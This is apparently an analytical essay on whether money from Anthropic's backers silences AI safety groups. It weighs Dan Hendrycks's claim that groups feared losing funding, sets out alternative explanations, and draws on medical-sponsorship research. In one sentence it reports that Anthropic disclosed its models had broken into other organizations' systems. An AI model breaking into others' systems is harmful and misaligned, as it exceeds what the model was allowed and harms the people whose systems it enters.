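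Fear is an especially poor explanation in Encode's case, because Calvin had already published a list of complaints under his own name in October that covered the same ground as all three of CAIS's charges. He may not have been asked to sign, or he may have disliked the wording or the other signatories.

Eight of the ten groups sorted earlier have taken money from Anthropic's backers, and three of those eight had a leader on the early list. One of the other two, the Future of Life Institute, did too. If its leaders hadn't signed, the share would have been higher among the groups that took this money. Because one group could reverse the comparison, it doesn't show whether funding kept anyone from signing.

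### Hendrycks's claim about private agreement

Hendrycks says the names are missing because "numerous" safety groups agreed with the statement privately but feared losing relationships or future funding.

The Center for AI Safety makes a more general version of the argument in its newsletter. It says that safety organizations have criticized Anthropic relatively little, and that organizations and researchers hold back for fear of losing future funding or career opportunities. The newsletter doesn't describe any conversation in which someone admitted this.

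Both sides of the funding argument can use the statement. A defender of the grantees can point out that CAIS, which has taken more than $1 million from Tallinn's fund, organized a public attack on a company he invested in. A critic can answer that most of CAIS's peers stayed out because they were afraid. Both points could be true. CAIS's example shows that money from Anthropic's backers doesn't silence every group that takes it, but it may still silence some.

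How much weight Hendrycks's claim deserves depends partly on what he could know. If he or his staff asked groups to sign, he knows firsthand who refused and what they told him, but not why they refused. People often turn down a request with whatever excuse is least likely to start an argument, and "we agree with you but can't risk signing" is a kind way to refuse a colleague. Some groups may have meant it, while others may have thought the statement was unfair and not wanted to say so. A group that was afraid to sign might also have preferred to complain about the wording.

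He doesn't name the groups, so no one can ask them directly. "Numerous" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many groups he approached. If six out of ten said they were afraid, the field has a serious problem, but if it was six out of a hundred, most groups had other reasons or no strong view.

Hendrycks doesn't cite a threat by any funder. A group can be afraid without one, especially if it has watched other groups lose their grants, but whether there was a threat affects who is to blame. If Moskovitz or Tallinn had warned a grantee not to sign, that would be pressure by a current funder. Hendrycks describes fear about money that hasn't arrived, and much of the money that safety groups now hope for would come from Anthropic's founders and employees. A group with no grant from any of Anthropic's backers could still hope for a share of the $112 billion that the founders have pledged.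 If it stayed silent for that reason, it would be censoring itself, but this wouldn't support the accusation against groups that Moskovitz and Tallinn already fund.

Relationships and careers also make it harder to attribute grantees' silence to funding. A researcher who keeps quiet because friends work at Anthropic, or because they'd like a job there, would do the same if the government funded every safety group.

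#### Hendrycks's own interests

Hendrycks has ties to Anthropic's rivals. He became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023 and began advising Scale AI, a training-data supplier, in 2024. Meta later bought nearly half of Scale. xAI and Scale each paid him a token salary of one dollar, and he held no shares in xAI, so he had little direct financial reason to attack Anthropic. But an adviser can also come to sympathize with the people he advises. If he still held either role in November 2026, he should have mentioned it when he asked people to distrust a competitor.

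His ties may matter more to his choice to criticize Anthropic than to his claim about private conversations. xAI received an F on the Future of Life Institute's latest scorecard, while Anthropic received the highest grade. The statement's reason for focusing on Anthropic is that the company trades on its reputation for safety. That argument is reasonable, but xAI's advisers have an obvious reason to favor it.

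Hendrycks also benefits if people believe that many groups secretly agreed with him. That belief makes the statement seem more widely supported than its list of names shows, and it lets each refusal count as evidence for his side.

His organization, CAIS, has overstated a closely related point. The newsletter calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly [the AI safety field's] sole funder". This is wrong on the public record, because fortunes from Facebook and cryptocurrency have paid for much of the field, and most of the money from Anthropic's founders and staff hasn't arrived yet. CAIS may have been thinking of Karnofsky's years at Open Philanthropy, but he was recommending how to spend other people's money there, which CAIS should know after dealing with these funders for years.

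#### Reasons to believe him

CAIS probably hurt its funding prospects by speaking out. It had already lost Open Philanthropy's support, so it had less to fear from Coefficient Giving than Redwood did, but it still takes money from Tallinn and could have hoped for gifts from Anthropic's staff. It antagonized likely donors just before what may be the largest wave of giving the field has seen. People who give something up to make a claim are usually more believable than people who gain by it, and Hendrycks both gave something up and gained.

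The claim is also plausible, because nonprofits in every field worry about offending donors. If some groups were afraid to sign, they would also be afraid to say so, so the lack of a named witness is only weak evidence against Hendrycks's claim.

He could make the claim much stronger without exposing anyone. CAIS could publish how many groups it asked, how many replied, and how many gave fear, disagreement or a general policy against joint statements as their reason. These counts would still depend on what people were willing to tell CAIS, but they would be more precise than "numerous". CAIS could also show the replies to a journalist who agreed to withhold the names.

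### How others responded

No safety group seems to have said publicly that it agreed with the statement but was afraid to sign. None seems to have denied Hendrycks's account either, or said that it was asked to sign and refused because it thought the text was wrong. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to everyone involved, attributes the split to differing beliefs. It divides "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear AI could cause a catastrophe, into Anthropic loyalists, who think a careful company must win the race, and a faction that wants to stop the race. It puts the statement's organizers in the second group. It includes no reporting on who declined to sign, and it caricatures the people who want a halt.

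But the division fits the list of names fairly well. Soares, Elmore and the leaders of the Future of Life Institute all belong to organizations that want AI development stopped or sharply restricted, so they had reason to oppose Anthropic whoever paid their salaries. Likewise, a group that thinks powerful AI is coming anyway, and that Anthropic is the least bad company to build it, could refuse to sign without hiding anything.

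Some of Anthropic's critics take a position close to that. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives" and not good enough for the situation. Someone with that view could agree with every complaint in the statement and still not accept its conclusion. CAIS concedes part of this in its newsletter, which gives two possible reasons for the lack of criticism: Anthropic's deep ties to the field and the widespread assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. People who assume this aren't censoring themselves, even if they're mistaken. CAIS then describes the fear of lost funding as a fact, without showing how it ruled out the second reason.

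### What funders and grantees have said about pressure

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is one of the few critics who accuse a funder from their own experience. She knows that Coefficient Giving turned her group down, but she is inferring that it did so to serve Anthropic's interests. A grantmaker that dislikes protests or thinks a pause is unachievable might also reject PauseAI US. Internal notes on her application could show the reason, but applicants don't get to see them.

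Tallinn has discussed his investment with critics on a forum. One critic told him that investing in an AI company can look like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to speak out about the company later. Tallinn agreed, and added that another forum member had declined to invest largely to avoid signalling approval. He seems to have been agreeing more with the point about endorsement than with the one about the difficulty of speaking out, because he didn't say whether he had ever held back criticism of Anthropic.

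He also recalled discussing the question at the time with "nate & eliezer", presumably Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He didn't report what they advised. But if they could discuss with him whether to invest in Anthropic at all, they probably didn't consider his stake off limits.

Tallinn knows firsthand why he invested and what worried him. His argument that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere is a guess, though as an experienced investor he was well placed to make it. He acknowledged that naming sympathetic investors may have helped the company recruit its first staff. None of this shows whether his grantees feel free to criticize Anthropic, and he would be among the last to know if they didn't.

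One of Tallinn's answers bears on how much the grantees' funding depended on Anthropic's share price. The critic noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but that the fund's evaluators had sometimes been unable to make all the grants they wanted. Tallinn attributed the shortfall partly to cryptocurrency prices and to how much of his wealth he could turn into cash. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a grantee worried about its next payment in those years had more reason to watch cryptocurrency prices than Anthropic's value, though the listing may have changed that.

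Funders' own statements can also show what they tolerate. When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the 14th person to repost him with a comment worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, according to amuse on X. If that's accurate, and the comment was friendly to Coxon, an employee of the grantmaker publicly spread an attack on Anthropic within half an hour. About an hour later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning while still working there. A grantee who saw these posts would have had some reason to think criticizing Anthropic was safe.

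The same newsletter, which is critical of Tallinn's grantees, acknowledges that no document shows him directing anyone's post. This is useful because it comes from a critic who was looking for such a document, but a funder who wanted silence wouldn't need to ask for it in writing.

Grantees who deny that funders interfere have mostly described their rules. Cillian Crosson points to the Tarbell Center's editorial independence, and METR points to the kinds of money it refuses. As Tarbell's director, Crosson should know whether a donor has ever asked it to change or drop a story, but he is much less likely to know about a story that a reporter never suggested. Alexander Berger insists that Coefficient Giving isn't the "Anthropic Foundation," but he too can speak only for what his organization intends, not for what its grantees fear.

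Oliver Habryka's decision to publicize Anthropic's staff agreements is stronger evidence than a denial would be. He knows from experience what it's like to embarrass a company that one of his funders has invested in. But he was already known for speaking bluntly, and a young group with one large donor might judge the risk differently.

The most useful witness would be someone who drafted a criticism of Anthropic, decided not to publish it because of a grant, and kept the draft. No one like this seems to have come forward. The best people to ask would be former staff of Redwood, METR or Transformer who have left the field, because they would know how those groups decided what to publish and no longer need the money.

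## Separating the effect of money from other causes

If a full count found that grantees go easier on Anthropic than unlinked groups do, fear of losing money would be one possible reason. There are at least five others, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Self-censorship | A group criticizes Anthropic more boldly after its lab-linked funding ends |
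| Funder selection | No group changes what it says, but harsh critics of Anthropic get less money than equally harsh critics of OpenAI |
| Better conduct by Anthropic | Unlinked groups criticize Anthropic less too, and everyone gets harsher when it behaves worse |
| Friendships and job moves | Criticism depends on who knows whom, even in groups with no lab-linked money |
| Shared beliefs about risk | Nothing changes when funding ends, and groups with the same funder disagree about Anthropic |
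| Private influence | Groups raise complaints with Anthropic first and go public if it ignores them |

### Self-censorship

To measure whether a group speaks more freely after its grant ends, researchers need to compare it with similar groups whose funding didn't change. Suppose a group published 4 critiques of Anthropic in the year before its grant ended and 8 in the year after, while similar groups that kept their grants each went from 4 to 6. The groups that kept their grants also published more critiques, so at most 2 of the 8 could be due to the lost grant. Even those 2 might not be due to it if the funder left because it saw the group becoming more hostile to Anthropic.

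The case of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) comes closest to a test. Open Philanthropy's 2023 exit grant covered about one more year, so the money had probably run out by the end of 2024. CAIS made its harshest known attack on Anthropic in November 2026. If Open Philanthropy's money had been the main thing keeping CAIS quiet, CAIS should have become more critical sooner. But CAIS was still taking Tallinn's money, and by 2026 Anthropic had given it more to criticize.

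Safety groups could hope for much more in future gifts in late 2026 than in 2024. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. CAIS and Encode's Nathan Calvin became harsher on Anthropic as the expected sums grew, whereas their criticism should have softened if the hope of gifts kept critics quiet. Hendrycks's claim that other groups stayed silent out of fear could still be true, because there would be no criticism from them to count.

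### Funder selection

A funder can reduce Anthropic's share of criticism even if every group stays honest and aims the same proportion of its critiques at Anthropic. In an invented example, ten groups each publish 10 critiques of AI companies a year. Five aim half their critiques at Anthropic and the other five aim a fifth, so Anthropic gets 35 of the 100. A funder then doubles the size of the five milder groups, and they publish twice as much. Anthropic now gets 45 critiques out of 150, so its share falls from 35% to 30%.

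Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded groups that attack Anthropic, including MIRI, CAIS and Encode. It also supports the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo and Calvin were among the first three people to add a comment when reposting Jacob Coxon's attack on Anthropic and OpenAI.

Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 while Anthropic was trying to weaken the bill, and the fund's recommended grant to Encode rose about tenfold the next year. The AI Futures Project went from $505,000 to more than $2 million over the same period, according to amuse on X, which opposes both groups. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the fund punishes Anthropic's critics.

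The fund made those recommendations before the much harsher attacks of October and November 2026. Its 2027 round will probably show more clearly than its 2026 round whether it tolerates such attacks, since the recommenders may have made most of their 2026 choices before they happened.

There is less evidence about Coefficient Giving. It is the main funder of Transformer, which revealed that Anthropic had restricted its $20 million gift to Public First Action, and there is no public sign that Transformer lost funding over the story. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded CAIS, but it stopped three years before CAIS organized its statement against Anthropic, so the statement can't be why it stopped.

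In late 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, though "too infrequently". The staff member added that grantees regularly backed policies that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose. A colleague collected examples, but the list wrongly included writers at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The claim was about AI companies in general, so it would be true even if most of the criticism was of OpenAI.

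There seems to be no public case of either funder dropping a group for attacking Anthropic. Both have turned down groups that might have criticized the company, but funders reject most applicants.

One of those rejected applicants, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress on AI safety. Its director posted the email in which Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Open Philanthropy didn't mention Anthropic in the email. It praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and its lobbying record. It also said it had a particularly high bar for lobbying groups, because their less favorable tax treatment makes donations to them scarce.

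The director's main complaint was that AI safety funders don't score applications against written criteria. Open Philanthropy has published criteria, but says it weighs them "holistically". Scores would make it easier to spot a group that did well on every criterion and was still rejected, though they wouldn't expose a hidden motive.

The director also estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He suspected that grantmakers, who mostly have research backgrounds, favor the kind of work they know. Such a preference would leave fewer people to criticize any AI company in public, but it gives no reason to expect Anthropic to benefit more than OpenAI.

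#### Good Ventures' restrictions

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but Good Ventures could decline to pay for them. Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. An Open Philanthropy staff member said that the boundaries of this restriction were fuzzy and might shift, and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. Good Ventures had also recently stopped funding some organizations that work on catastrophic risks, and other donors had started funding some of them.

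The staff member gave general reasons why a project might suit another donor better, such as a funder's preferences, the project's size or how soon it needed the money. None of the known restrictions or reasons concerns criticism of Anthropic.

The restriction on right-of-center groups could still protect Anthropic by accident, even if Moskovitz had never invested in the company. Some of Anthropic's loudest opponents are on the American right, so a foundation that avoids right-leaning advocacy may pass over some people who would criticize the company harshly.

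The staff member also acknowledged that some groups may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies. A critic replied that finding other donors was harder than this suggested, and guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt a group's chances of a grant. But a foundation that dislikes criticism of itself may not mind criticism of a company it has shares in.

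One critic of the funding loop predicts that by 2031, funding for groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will have grown more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. The outcome would help show whether donors are selecting against strict critics. The funding increases for Encode and the AI Futures Project don't fit the prediction, but they came before Anthropic's employees could give much money away.

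### Better conduct by Anthropic

If grantees criticize Anthropic less because it behaves better than its rivals, people who don't depend on the funders should also criticize it less. They often seem to. University researchers with weaker ties to Anthropic's backers also put it near the top of their scorecards. Fortune (2026) noted in September that several researchers had quit AI companies with public warnings, but that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes and OpenAI had drawn most of the public criticism. People who quit these companies don't usually need a grant from Moskovitz. But someone who leaves Anthropic with a lot of its shares has a larger personal stake in the company than any grantee, so money could also explain their silence.

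In his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's conduct by citing its support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of dangerous biological information, its delay of Mythos, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

Calvin's list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. The two lists barely overlap, so how a critic judges Anthropic depends heavily on which choices matter most to them.

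The timing of the criticism also fits the explanation that groups are responding to Anthropic's conduct. In 2026 Anthropic weakened its RSP, disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems and proposed overriding state laws. Its critics became harsher over the same months, although their financial reasons to be polite were growing. Conduct can't explain why a group would respond more gently to Anthropic than to OpenAI when both do the same thing.

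### Friendships and job moves

People find it harder to accuse a friend of recklessness than a stranger, and harder to attack a company they may want to work for. Many people in AI safety know someone at Anthropic. One forum member, who kept spreadsheets of the field, estimated that about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent worked there. Another forum member doubted the estimate, which weights people by a subjective judgment of their talent, but even half that share would mean that many people in the field have friends at Anthropic.

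Some of the ties are close. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, once worked with Dario Amodei and shared a house with him, according to The Blaze, citing the New York Post. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, kept recommending Anthropic to talented engineers after the company began selling its models.

If friendship explains the gap, a university researcher with friends at Anthropic but no grants should go easier on the company than a grantee who knows nobody there. Comparing what people wrote before and after 2021 wouldn't separate the effects of friendship and money, because Anthropic's well-connected founders started the company and got its first big investors that same year.

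Several people with close ties to Anthropic have criticized it. Joe Benton did so when he left its safety team for METR. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, where she wrote that Anthropic had passed its own threshold for dangerous acceleration. These cases show that friendship doesn't stop everyone from criticizing Anthropic, but people who stayed quiet for a friend's sake are much harder to find.

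Friendships with people at Anthropic may now do less to restrain critics. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, November 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If friendship had been restraining critics, they should become harsher from now on, even if their funding stays the same.

### Shared beliefs about risk

Someone who thinks Anthropic is the least bad company to build powerful AI might hold back a fair criticism because it could help OpenAI or xAI, even if they received no grant. They would be much more likely to voice that criticism if they were persuaded that Anthropic was no safer than its rivals, but not if they lost their funding.

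It helps to compare groups that share a funder but disagree about the AI race. MIRI and METR have both received money from Tallinn, who is a much more important donor to MIRI. Yet MIRI's Nate Soares has been far harsher on Anthropic than METR's Chris Painter. MIRI wants to halt the race, while METR works with the companies in it, and this explains the difference better than the money does.

Beliefs also lead people outside this circle to criticize Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the company's focus on distant catastrophes, but a grantee who thinks the catastrophes are close will approve of that focus.

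A group's beliefs are the hardest cause to separate from funder selection, because funders tend to choose people who agree with them. To tell whether the beliefs came before the money, one would have to read what the group's founders wrote about Anthropic before their first grant.

#### Did the worry come before the companies?

People worried about AI safety before the AI companies existed, which is a good reply to those who think AI safety is a front for the industry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to commentators who say that AI companies warn of disaster to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get their competitors banned.

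He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried an arms race would push safety aside.

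This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. Nobody in 2013 could have been protecting shares in a company that didn't exist.

Some of the people Alexander cites are less independent than the survey. He counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to warn about AI. Christiano is Amodei's former housemate, and Kokotajlo's nonprofit lists Tallinn's fund among its main funders. Alexander's argument would still hold without all three, since the survey and the dates don't depend on them.

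But the argument explains why people warn about AI, while grantees are accused of criticizing AI companies unevenly. A researcher could have sincerely feared AI since 2013 and still go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI. That fear could even be the reason, if the researcher thinks Anthropic is the best hope of avoiding disaster. The survey Alexander cites asked about AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure whether respondents treat companies differently. To test for uneven scrutiny, researchers could describe the same broken commitment to two groups of respondents, name Anthropic in one version and OpenAI in the other, and compare the ratings.

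### Private influence

Some groups may criticize Anthropic mildly in public because they think they can change more by talking to it in private. Open Philanthropy tried something similar with OpenAI, hoping its 2017 grant would give it a say over safety. Like an evaluator that wants to keep its access, a group with this strategy has reason to keep Anthropic's goodwill, but it stays quiet to get results rather than to avoid a loss. It should therefore criticize Anthropic publicly when private advice fails, whereas a group afraid of losing its funding would stay silent.

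METR's record partly fits. Painter saw a draft of the new RSP before it was public, and Anthropic changed a risk report while METR was reviewing it. In May 2026, METR still thought Anthropic hadn't supported one of Anthropic's conclusions, and it published that judgment.

But public criticism has also influenced Anthropic. Its federal affairs chief promised to rewrite part of the draft bill after Calvin, Mowshowitz and others attacked it publicly. Some critics reject private persuasion entirely. One wrote on a forum that it wasn't his job to convince Anthropic's staff, because their financial incentives made them the hardest people to convince.

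Another forum member made a broader accusation, that people around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic played down their fears about AI to avoid looking alarmist and to build political influence. People in the discussion disagreed over whether anyone had said this, and nobody produced a clear quotation. If they did play down their fears, that would have softened criticism of every AI company, so it wouldn't explain a gap between criticism of Anthropic and criticism of OpenAI.

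Outsiders can't see most private advice, so a group can easily claim after the fact that it raised its objections with Anthropic privately. It could make that claim checkable by writing down its objections at the time and publishing them later, along with what Anthropic did in response.

### Sponsorship effects in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how funding affects findings far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI safety. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

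The reported risk ratio of 1.27 for favorable results means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favored a product, 63 or 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
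| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | – |

Sloppy methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. If lab-linked money has a similar effect on AI safety groups, the effect may show up more in how they describe Anthropic's faults than in which faults they find, and counting critiques wouldn't reveal it.

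The figure for harms is the most relevant to safety groups, which mostly look for dangers. It is also the least certain, because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3. The medical evidence therefore doesn't show whether sponsors' money makes researchers report fewer harms.

Newer data suggest that the degree of dependence matters. Among the 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of those funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. By analogy, Redwood's very large grant from one funder should be a greater concern than the small part of METR's budget that comes from Tallinn. But companies may pay the whole cost of the trials they most expect to succeed, so the money may not have caused the difference.

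Drug company sponsorship is a poor comparison for the funding of advocacy groups. A drug company that sponsors a trial is paying for a study of its own product, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn are investors in Anthropic who mostly fund groups to do general work on AI. A closer medical parallel would be a charity that owns shares in a drug company and supports a patients' group that sometimes comments on the company's drugs, but Lundh and colleagues didn't study that arrangement. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be closer to a drug company's sponsorship if it paid for assessments of Anthropic.

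Clinical trials are also easier to compare than the work of AI safety groups. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports disclose who funded the trial, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough for their results to be pooled. AI safety groups publish letters, scorecards, posts and test results, which share no standard outcome, and their funding is often hard to trace.

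The Cochrane review also drew on more than 8,000 trials. Suppose that unlinked groups judged Anthropic favorably half the time, and that lab-linked money raised this by the same ratio of 1.27, to about 64%. A study would need about 210 independent assessments from linked groups and another 210 from unlinked ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. METR, which has probably examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside group, has published five major assessments.
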